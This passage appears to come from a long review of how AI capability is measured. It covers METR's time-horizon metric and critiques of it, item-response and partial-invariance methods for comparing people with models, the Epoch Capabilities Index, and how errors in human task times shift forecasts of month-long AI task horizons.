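The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept the old results for models from before 2023. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the trend describes progress on a particular collection of tasks.

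The added long tasks made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise, though only for a while. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, estimated at about that time, also depended heavily on a few tasks. Excluding the tasks METR had made public reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks.

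By May 2026, METR was warning that this suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, and the best models failed few of them. With so few failures, the data barely constrain the task length at which a model's success curve falls to 50%.

Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks for the November 2026 update. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold a year at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

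Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon from February and the 27-hour one from November come from different sets of tasks, and most of the alternative analyses that METR tried in March put the Opus 4.6 figure below 12 hours. Calculating a doubling time from the two would therefore be a mistake. It would give just over one doubling in nine months and suggest a sharp slowdown.

The human times for the new tasks are also estimates, which Newsroom America describes as far longer than those in the original suite. If these estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, roughly one in five is wrong by more than a factor of four, so a task listed at 27 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 60. Using many tasks reduces the effect of such errors if they are independent, but not if the estimators tend to be wrong in the same direction. Checking for that would mean paying skilled people to spend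 several days on each task.

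## Whether human working time predicts difficulty for AI systems

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. If a model with a two-hour horizon did almost as well on ten-hour tasks as on ten-minute ones, its horizon would hardly help predict which tasks it can complete.

METR's chart of horizons over time also depends on a stronger assumption, built into METR's formula, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These tenfold rises are equal gains in ability only if the assumption holds. Checking it requires a more flexible formula.

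### Converting human time into difficulty

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian made this check with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their main model is

log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty

difficulty = f(log₂(human time)) + family effect + task effect

Each AI system has its own ability, each task has its own difficulty, and all systems share one slope. The function f gives the average difficulty, for AI systems, of tasks that take people a given time. The other two terms allow for tasks that are harder or easier than average for their human time. The family effect applies to a whole family of similar tasks (METR's suite has 79 families), and the task effect applies to a single task. A large task effect is much like differential item functioning (DIF), because the task is unusually hard or easy for AI systems compared with other tasks that take people as long.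 If f were a straight line and both effects were zero, the model would be METR's formula with the same slope for all systems.

Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty for AI systems follow any smooth curve that never falls as human working time increases. The best-fitting curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so on average a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one.

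Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 in the flat region and by 0.6 outside it. A tenfold increase in human time is about 3.3 doublings, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires a gain in ability of 0.33, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a gain of 2.0. The two increases look the same on METR's chart, but the second requires six times the gain in ability. These gains are measured in log-odds of success on METR's tasks, so they don't show which increase matters more to users.

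When Nguyen and Fithian left out some task families and predicted the results on them, their flexible curve was also more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat region therefore casts doubt on estimates of how fast AI progressed around the time of GPT-4, but it hardly changes the horizons of the strongest systems in the data.

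The cause of the flat region is unclear. It may be the time people spend on short tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varies from task to task, it creates differences in human time that are unrelated to difficulty for AI, which would flatten the curve. A constant overhead would steepen the curve, because a large difference in difficulty would fall within a narrow range of times. For example, with five minutes added to each, tasks that need one minute and five minutes of real work would become 6-minute and 10-minute tasks. The flat region could also be an accident of the task mix. METR noted in March 2026 that, with only about 230 tasks, the types of task that happen to be common at a certain length have a lot of influence.

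### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two criteria for judging a horizon. *Predictiveness* means that human time predicts how difficult a task is for AI systems, and therefore whether they succeed. *Comparability* means that equal ratios of human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty anywhere on the scale. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole, but poorly for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so steps in that range cannot be compared with steps elsewhere.

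Their first diagnostic plot shows each task as a dot, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations. The curve f runs through the dots. A straight line with slope r on such a plot accounts for r² of the variation in difficulty, so a line with slope 0.71 accounts for half. Where f is at least this steep, human time predicts at least as much of the difficulty as all other factors combined. Comparability requires f to be equally steep everywhere, but it has a visible kink at 2 to 30 minutes.

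The second plot shows how the chance of success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, has changed as newer AI systems came out. If human time predicts difficulty, the seven curves are well separated, and uneven gaps between them indicate a problem with comparability. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together. The AI system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed at each task length than the one with a 4-minute horizon, although its horizon was almost four times as long.

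Both plots rest on the assumptions that the tasks represent real work, that testers measured the human times well, and that one ability per system and one difficulty per task are enough. The data give some reason to doubt the last assumption. If METR's formula were right and repeated runs were independent, the runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of pairings of an AI system with a task, but the actual figure is 83%. Some tasks evidently suit some systems for reasons that neither overall ability nor human time captures.

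### What METR's chart measures

Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates each AI system's ability directly, before any conversion into hours. When they stretched and shifted these abilities to match METR's logarithmic scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996. A high R² is unsurprising because both measures rise with each generation of AI. It is more informative that the abilities match METR's horizons more closely than the model's own horizons do.

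The reason is that METR's formula estimates each system's ability from its results on all the tasks, and the flat region is only a small part of the range. The straight line is nearly right overall, so the ability estimate is too. The error arises when the formula converts that ability into minutes, because a correct conversion would have to allow for the flat region.

METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on METR's tasks, with hours as approximate labels on the axis. Progress looks roughly like a straight line on the ability scale, but exponential in hours, because each equal step in ability multiplies the human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth, but argue that the quantity on the chart shouldn't be called a time horizon if f is not a straight line.

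### Tasks of equal length, but unequal difficulty

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *BRIDGE* of the link between human time and difficulty. They estimated task difficulties on METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks from AI systems' results alone, and then compared them with human times. On METR's tasks, a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation.

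Much of this agreement comes from differences between the three collections that make up METR's suite. Choosing the right file from a list is easier than machine learning research for nearly all people and AI systems, and pooling such tasks produces a high R² even if human time predicts little within each collection. Within HCAST, human time accounts for about 48% of the variation in difficulty for AI, compared with 27% within the collection of very short tasks and 1% within RE-Bench. The RE-Bench figure means little because all its tasks count as about eight hours long. HCAST is the fairest test because it has the widest range of task lengths. Its 48% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69, which is well above the correlations on most exams between difficulty for people and for models but leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

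Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also found a wide spread. A sizable share of tasks were as hard for AI systems as typical tasks that take people 22 times as long. Moss saw little curvature in the relation between difficulty and log human time, but the main analysis left out AI systems older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the straight line fits results from that era worst.

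Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length matters most for time horizons at high success rates. Suppose a model has an 80% chance (log-odds of 1.39) of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for its length. If half of the tasks of that length are harder by two units of log-odds and half are easier by two, its chances are 35% and 97%, and it succeeds on only 66% overall. If its chance on the average task were 50%, the harder and easier tasks would balance, and it would still succeed on 50% overall. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks drawn at random.

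METR's published figure for that model was about 15 minutes, and Moss argued that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold by ignoring the spread. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, hard and easy, so the curve already reflects the spread. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's horizons are for tasks of average difficulty. Meanwhile, a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason this result differs from Moss's is that Moss treated researchers' rough guesses at human times as exact, so errors in the guesses looked like real differences in difficulty.

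*WeirdML Time Horizons* analyzes 17 unusual machine learning problems, each with five target scores from 25% to 95%. The benchmark's author had language models estimate how long a person would need to reach each target. GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon on the high targets than on the low ones. The author suggests that reaching 95% on one problem may take a single clever idea, while reaching 50% on another may take hours of routine coding, at which AI has a huge advantage. This seems plausible, but nobody timed any people, and for three of the problems the models' estimates were three to eight times as long as the author's own.

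### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by Kwa and Cheng, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for competition maths, science questions and programming contests were 50 to 200 minutes or more, similar to those on METR's own tasks. Horizons for tests of operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. One known cause is inaccurate clicking, which was involved in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on one such benchmark. Clicking on the right spot takes people little effort, so human working time is a poor guide to this kind of difficulty.

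Horizons can be meaningful within a domain even if they differ between domains. If every screen task were harder for AI systems by the same amount, human time could still predict which screen tasks they fail. But a single horizon for "AI" would depend on the mix of domains. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and METR (2026) puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

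Kwa and Cheng also left a benchmark out of the main analysis if task length predicted success too weakly, which they defined as a doubling of task length lowering the log-odds of success by less than 0.25 for more than half of the models. On METR's own tasks, the average drop per doubling is about 0.6.

Video length only weakly predicted how difficult questions about videos were for AI systems. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which has little practical meaning. Kwa and Cheng then tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, counting only the parts of each video that contained the answer. Its success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points per doubling, and the 95% interval included zero. However, video length is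 not the same as human working time, because a person can skip through an hour of footage quickly. Actual human times might predict difficulty better, but Kwa and Cheng could not find data on them.

The price of a job, another possible substitute for human working time, did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The jobs resemble METR's tasks, and in January 2026 Kwa still didn't know why price failed to predict success.

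Even where human time predicted AI success, the relationship varied. Success fell much more steeply with human time on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, than on METR's tasks. For the two slopes to match, the hard contest problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, which Kwa and Cheng consider unlikely. A doubling of the horizon can therefore mean a larger gain in one domain than in another. On GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, human time predicted the failures of GPT-4 Turbo but barely predicted those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its few remaining failures may come from faulty questions, and human time would not predict those failures.

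### Text tasks from thousands of jobs

The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, had 41 language models answer specific examples of them, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The raters also said how long each task takes a person.

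Success rates fell very slowly as length increased. The table compares the slopes for a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length. The video slope is a rough estimate from Gemini 1.5 Pro's two scores, assuming the videos were about 1 and 45 minutes long.

| Data | Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, average for one AI system | 0.6 | 17% |
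| METR's tasks, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 34% |
| Kwa and Cheng's minimum | 0.25 | 40% |
| Video questions | 0.14 | 49% |
| Text tasks from many jobs | 0.08 | 53% |

These job tasks don't meet Kwa and Cheng's standard for calculating a time horizon. Subject matter alone can't explain why these results differ from METR's, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was also only about 0.09.

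Mertens and colleagues tested several other explanations. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope on METR's data. Fitting each language model separately did not produce steep slopes on the job tasks. Mertens and colleagues consider it implausible that errors in the reported times account for the whole gap, because the errors would typically have to be as large as a factor of 5.5. They suspect that the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and the job tasks often don't.

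The design of the study may also have flattened the slope. Each task had to fit into one self-contained prompt, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Condensing a week of work this way may remove much of what makes it hard, such as keeping track of many files. Inconsistent ratings also flatten a slope. If models truly succeeded on 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, but raters decided four cases in ten by a coin toss, the measured rates would be 68% and 32%.

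The choice of tasks could have affected both studies, in opposite directions. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This may have removed many long tasks that models would fail, which would make human time look less predictive than it is. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so its suite may include few long tasks that models can do easily, which would make human time look more predictive than it is.

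A flat slope also makes horizons grow misleadingly fast:

doubling time in years = fall in log-odds per doubling of length / yearly gain in log-odds

On the job tasks, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks, even though success on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from about 60% to just over 70% in five quarters. The log-odds of success rose by about 0.36 a year and fell by 0.08 with each doubling of task length, so the horizon doubled every 0.08 / 0.36 = 0.22 years, or 2.7 months. If the log-odds fell by 0.6 per doubling, as on METR's tasks, the same yearly gain would double the horizon only every 20 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

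### Untidy tasks and different kinds of work

Real work is often untidy, with unclear goals, changing circumstances or mistakes that can't be undone. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's original tasks of a minute or longer on 16 such features. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the untidier half, and argues that this should have been METR's headline result. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is long out of date. The comparison also doesn't separate untidiness from length, and if the untidier tasks were longer, models would have failed more of them anyway. Still, tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in untidiness, which is one likely source of the spread that Moss found.

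The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), according to figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). With METR's average slope, a gap that large would correspond to tasks that take people about 16 times as long. If the coding tasks don't take people that much longer than the checks, they are harder for the agents in ways that human time doesn't measure.

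### METR's check of its own model

In March 2026, METR tested how much its horizons depend on the choice of curve. The alternatives included curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and curves with no fixed shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

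To compare the formulas, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it. The predictions were best when all models had the same slope. With a common slope, the model with the longer 50% horizon also has the longer 80% horizon, so differences between the 50% and 80% rankings may be mostly noise.

METR also tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI system, but these curves did not predict better than the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curve to all 26 systems at once, which is probably why they could detect the flat region. None of METR's alternatives allowed a task's difficulty for AI to differ from its human time, although METR listed this as a reasonable change. METR ends its note by calling human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models".

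In an earlier reply to critics, METR accepted that the method does not suit every set of tasks. It defended the time horizon as an intuitive way to express benchmark results and described the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks as its main finding. The evidence mostly supports this narrower position, since it is on METR's tasks that human working time has predicted difficulty reasonably well.

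There is little evidence about very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight part of the curve must continue beyond the suite's limit of 30 hours. The curve could flatten again, so that horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, or steepen, so that horizons stall while ability keeps rising. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curve to the older suite, so it can't show whether human time predicts difficulty equally well on the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used for the 27-hour horizon.

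## Ways to compare that need weaker assumptions

The time people take on a task only partly predicts how hard it is for AI systems, and people's exam results usually predict this less well. Testers can still compare people with models, or models with one another, if they make weaker claims. The main options below are ordered from strongest to weakest assumptions.

| Option | What it assumes | What it gives up |
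|---|---|---|
| Partial invariance | Some items are equally difficult for people and models | Evidence about the gap from all other items |
| Profiles by type of item | Items of one type belong together | A single answer to who is better |
| Scales built from AI results | Benchmarks work the same way for all models | Comparison with people |
| Tests made for AI systems | The same, but for traits chosen with AI in mind | Comparison with people, and decades of work on human tests |

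### Partial invariance

A test with some biased items can still be useful. Under *partial invariance*, only some of the items have to work the same way for people and models, and those items alone determine the gap between the groups. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose anchor items for a reason that doesn't come from the answers.
2. Fit an item response model to everyone's answers, giving each anchor the same difficulty for people and models.
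3. Test every other item for differential item functioning (DIF) against the anchors.
4. Give each flagged item one difficulty for people and another for models, and fit the model again.
5. Repeat with other defensible anchor sets, and report all the results.

A flagged item still helps to rank models against models and people against people, but it no longer affects the gap between the groups. If we treat each group as having a single ability, the difference between the groups' log-odds of success on an item is

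gap on an item = models' lead in ability − extra difficulty for models

On an anchor, the extra difficulty is zero by assumption, so the gap equals the lead. This table gives the models' lead on two invented tests, each with three possible anchor sets:

| Anchors | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Calculations | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Word problems | 1.0 | −1.8 |

On test X, a tester can report that models are about one unit ahead, unless all three sets share a bias. On test Y, models are far ahead or well behind depending on the anchors, so the tester should report the whole range.

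The procedure fails when most items work differently for people and models. Suppose that four of ten items are fair and show a gap of 1, while the other six leaked into the models' training data and show a gap of 3. A tester who looks for items with similar gaps will keep the six leaked items, flag the four fair ones and report that the models lead by 3. If the gaps are scattered, the tester will mostly keep the items whose gaps are closest to the test's average.

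The 22-item chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues gave to students and chatbots illustrates the danger. Logistic regression left 12 items unflagged, and the Mantel-Haenszel method left five. The chatbots did at least as well as the students on ten of the 12 and on all five, so using either set as anchors would probably put the chatbots ahead. But both methods matched test-takers on their scores on the rest of the test. More diagrams would have lowered the chatbots' scores, and the methods might then have left different items unflagged.

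Finding anchors also takes a lot of data. If a share p of n independent test-takers get an item right, the standard error of the log-odds is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 931 students, half of them getting the item right, the 95% margin of error is about 0.13. The 120 chatbot runs, at a correlation of 0.5, are roughly equivalent to 11 independent test-takers. With 11, the margin is 1.2, three times the limit for negligible DIF. Reducing it to 0.4 would take about 100 unrelated models, or about 1,200 if 98% of them got the item right, and there are far fewer than 100 unrelated leading models.

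Even when partial invariance works, it narrows the claim a tester can make. If the tester flags every question with a diagram, the result applies only to chemistry without diagrams.

### Profiles and demand levels

A tester who can't defend any anchors can drop the total and report a *profile*, a separate result for each type of item. On the bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored well above the average first-time test-taker on multiple choice and slightly below on essays. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each part. The weights make no difference if a model beats people on every type of item, because it then also beats them on any mix of those types.

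Comparing profiles takes more items than comparing totals. With 100 items, a success rate of around 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the tester splits them into five types of 20 items, the margin for each type is about 22 points. The tester also has to define the types before seeing the results, since anyone can sort items afterwards into those that favour people and those that favour models.

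*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a general way to define types in advance. It has 18 scales, each for one kind of demand an item can make, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

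GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample of items, the rank correlation between its ratings and the consensus of five people ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the items by level, leaving out any that make a higher demand on another scale. They fit a logistic curve to the success rates and define the ability as the level where the curve passes through 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and averaged 62% on the items used to measure it. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. Other models' results don't affect the measured ability either.

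Such a profile can explain failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the item demands 4. Profiles also help explain why studies of AI reasoning seem to contradict one another. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another that demands more.

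Zhou and colleagues also checked whether demand levels predict which items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple program on the ratings and compared it with two programs that used the text of the questions. They scored each program by *AUROC*, the chance that it assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

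| What the program uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, with averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Demand levels do no better than the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they do better on new benchmarks. They also need much less training time once the items have ratings, at four seconds per model compared with 300 hours for Llama.

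Microsoft's summary reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure is probably the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B) rather than the share of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 and 0.82 for these two models, and only 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since the best models still solved a fair share of those at level 5. Today's models would need even harder items.

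### From demand levels to people

A demand level describes what an item requires, not how many people can do it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to connect the two with the formula

level = −log_B(share of the world's population who would succeed)

With a base B of 10, one person in 1,000 would succeed at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each scale, because the difficulty of a level depends on the base. At level 4, one person in 10,000 would succeed if the base is 10, but one in 81 would if the base is 3.

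Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues start with published results from tests such as PISA, an international school assessment. They then use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and other factors. The best version of the method made only small errors when they used subgroups to predict the results of a whole sample, but that is easier than predicting the results of people nobody has tested. By these estimates, current AI systems rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities.

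Placing people and models on the same demand scale brings back the assumption of invariance, because it assumes that the rated demands make items hard for both in the same way. Romero and colleagues reply that people's and models' errors correlate when difficulty is measured well, and they cite results on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. On most exams, however, the correlation between how hard items are for people and for AI systems has been modest. Both projects also leave out items that need pictures, which have produced some of the largest differences between people and models.

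### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers who only want to compare models can leave people out. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It applies the two-parameter item response model to whole benchmarks instead of single items, and renames ability *capability* and discrimination *slope*.

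Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose model M scores 50% on benchmark A and 27% on benchmark B, and both slopes are 1. Then B is one unit harder than A. If model L scored 50% on A and model N scored 50% on B, N is one unit more capable than L, even though they have no benchmark in common. The index needs such links because most models have taken few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

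A benchmark's slope determines how much more capable a model must be to raise its score by a given amount. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

As with single items, the formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so Epoch has to fix the scale by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 140 places a model halfway between those two and is not a percentage of human ability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged that the index had no human baseline at launch.

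Using one number for all abilities is a simplification, but a reasonable one for many purposes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. But the exceptions follow a pattern. In Ho and colleagues' data, some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. So invariance can also fail between model families. The method can't detect DIF among items within a benchmark because it uses only average scores.

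Ho and colleagues also converted capabilities into METR's time horizons. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. This conversion expresses the index in human task time, but it also brings in all the uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take people.

### Adding people to the index

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people on Ho and colleagues' scale by treating groups such as "average humans" and "domain experts" as if they were models, using scores from published studies. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than experts. Most of the average people's scores came from tests of common sense, which people find easy but AI systems have found hard, so the formula gave them a high capability score. Skilled generalists (educated people outside their own field), by contrast,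 had mostly taken hard science tests.

The lab then removed eight benchmarks on which human and AI difficulty seemed too different, and the groups fell into the expected order:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The benchmarks serve as anchors, and changing them reversed the order of the human groups. A sensible order among people doesn't show that the remaining 30 benchmarks are equally hard for people and models. The lab removed benchmarks that people find easy, which probably favours the models.

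The human data are also sparse. The domain experts' position is based on three scores, two from GPQA Diamond and one that MMLU's creators estimated. The "top performer" combines a mathematics medallist's score on one benchmark with a top player's score on another. Missing data also explain part of the original reversal. When the lab filled some gaps with its own estimates, most expert groups moved back above average people, even with all 38 benchmarks included.

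### Ability or size

Even among models, benchmark scores can rise together for reasons other than a shared ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard with the kind of factor model that psychologists use for human abilities. The dominant factor appeared to reflect mainly the models' size, measured by their number of parameters. If larger models do better at both law and coding, scores in the two subjects will rise together even if they require no common skill. Training a model further on law might then not improve its coding.

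Computer scientists often use *scaling laws* to predict scores directly from a model's size. Some versions extract capabilities from benchmark scores. Kearns argues that these don't account for measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular benchmarks and predict scores on other benchmarks less well.

The thesis combines the two approaches in a *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences a few capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores. The model also allows for error. In this model, the dominant factor disappeared. The estimated capabilities also predicted results on tasks not used to fit the model better than the scaling-law approach did.

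This is a useful check on whether a benchmark measures an ability such as reasoning or only model size. It is hard to apply to leading commercial models because their developers seldom publish parameter counts. It also can't show whether a reasoning score means the same thing for people, who have no parameter count and aren't included in the data.

### Tests made for AI systems

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. To illustrate the problem, they use a questionnaire item about being inventive. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait accounted for about 6%.

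This comparison can mislead because, if runs of one model differ only by chance, the loading will be low even if the item separates different models perfectly.

Sühr and colleagues argue more persuasively for measuring new traits. Personality tests cover traits on which people differ, and some of these, such as anxiety, may not be meaningful for a language model. Tests for AI could instead cover traits on which models differ, including some with no human counterpart. One candidate might be how much a model's answers change when a tester reorders the options.

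Researchers can also run experiments on models that psychologists can't run on people. They can repeat a test thousands of times without the model remembering it, or give several models the same extra training so that they are equally prepared. Such experiments can show what causes a difference in scores, while a DIF test only detects the difference.

It is still unclear how to calibrate a test for AI without an agreed population of models, and Sühr and colleagues warn that rapid progress may make such a population impossible to define. Invariance can also fail between models, so comparing only models with each other reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

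Sühr and colleagues also discuss the view that benchmarks work well for ranking models, whatever the benchmarks measure. When researchers recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks, but note that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models have learned from very different material, so a model's lead over people on one test may not carry over to another.

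The main objection to dropping human tests is that people would still want to know how models compare with human workers, and a scale made only for AI can't show this. Romero and colleagues consider this comparison critical for judging which tasks AI can automate and for informing policymakers about risks.

An employer can also get that information without human exams, by comparing people and models directly on its own work. It can then use a test made for AI to decide which new models are worth trying. If no model has tried a job, the employer would need some reason to think that the test predicts success in it.

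## What follows for AI forecasts

Forecasters use human-based scores to estimate how fast AI is improving, to predict when it will reach a threshold such as month-long tasks, and to infer what work it could then take over. These uses can fail separately. Forecasters can estimate the rate correctly even if METR got every human time wrong, as long as the errors are consistent. They can also have exact times and still misjudge what work AI could take over.

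### What errors in human times do to a forecast

Suppose the correct human time for a task depends on the reported time as follows:

correct time = k × (reported time)^c

If k is 2 and c is 1, every task takes people twice as long as reported. The exponent c allows the error to vary with task length. If c is below 1, the true ratio of long task times to short ones is smaller than the reported ratio.

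A reported horizon that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Putting this into the formula gives

correct horizon = k × H^c × 2^(c × t/d)

The factor k shifts the level but leaves the doubling time at d, while c changes the doubling time to d/c.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months. A work month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long, or 2.63 doublings away. If the trend continues, models will reach it about 9.5 months later, in early September 2027. The table shows how errors in the human times would change that date. The 2.3-fold error comes from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, and c = 0.8 is an invented value.

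| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported times are right | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| Tasks take people 2.3 times as long as reported | 62 hours | 3.6 months | 5.1 |
| Tasks take people 1/2.3 as long as reported | 12 hours | 3.6 months | 13.8 |
| c = 0.8, with 27-hour tasks timed correctly | 27 hours | 4.5 months | 11.8 |
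| c = 0.8, with one-hour tasks timed correctly | 14 hours | 4.5 months | 16.1 |

The 2.3-fold error moves the date by 4.3 months in either direction, whatever the threshold. The effect of c grows with the distance to the threshold. If 27-hour tasks are timed correctly, c = 0.8 delays reaching the work-month threshold by just over two months and the 2,000-hour work-year threshold by more than five, from 22 months away to 28.

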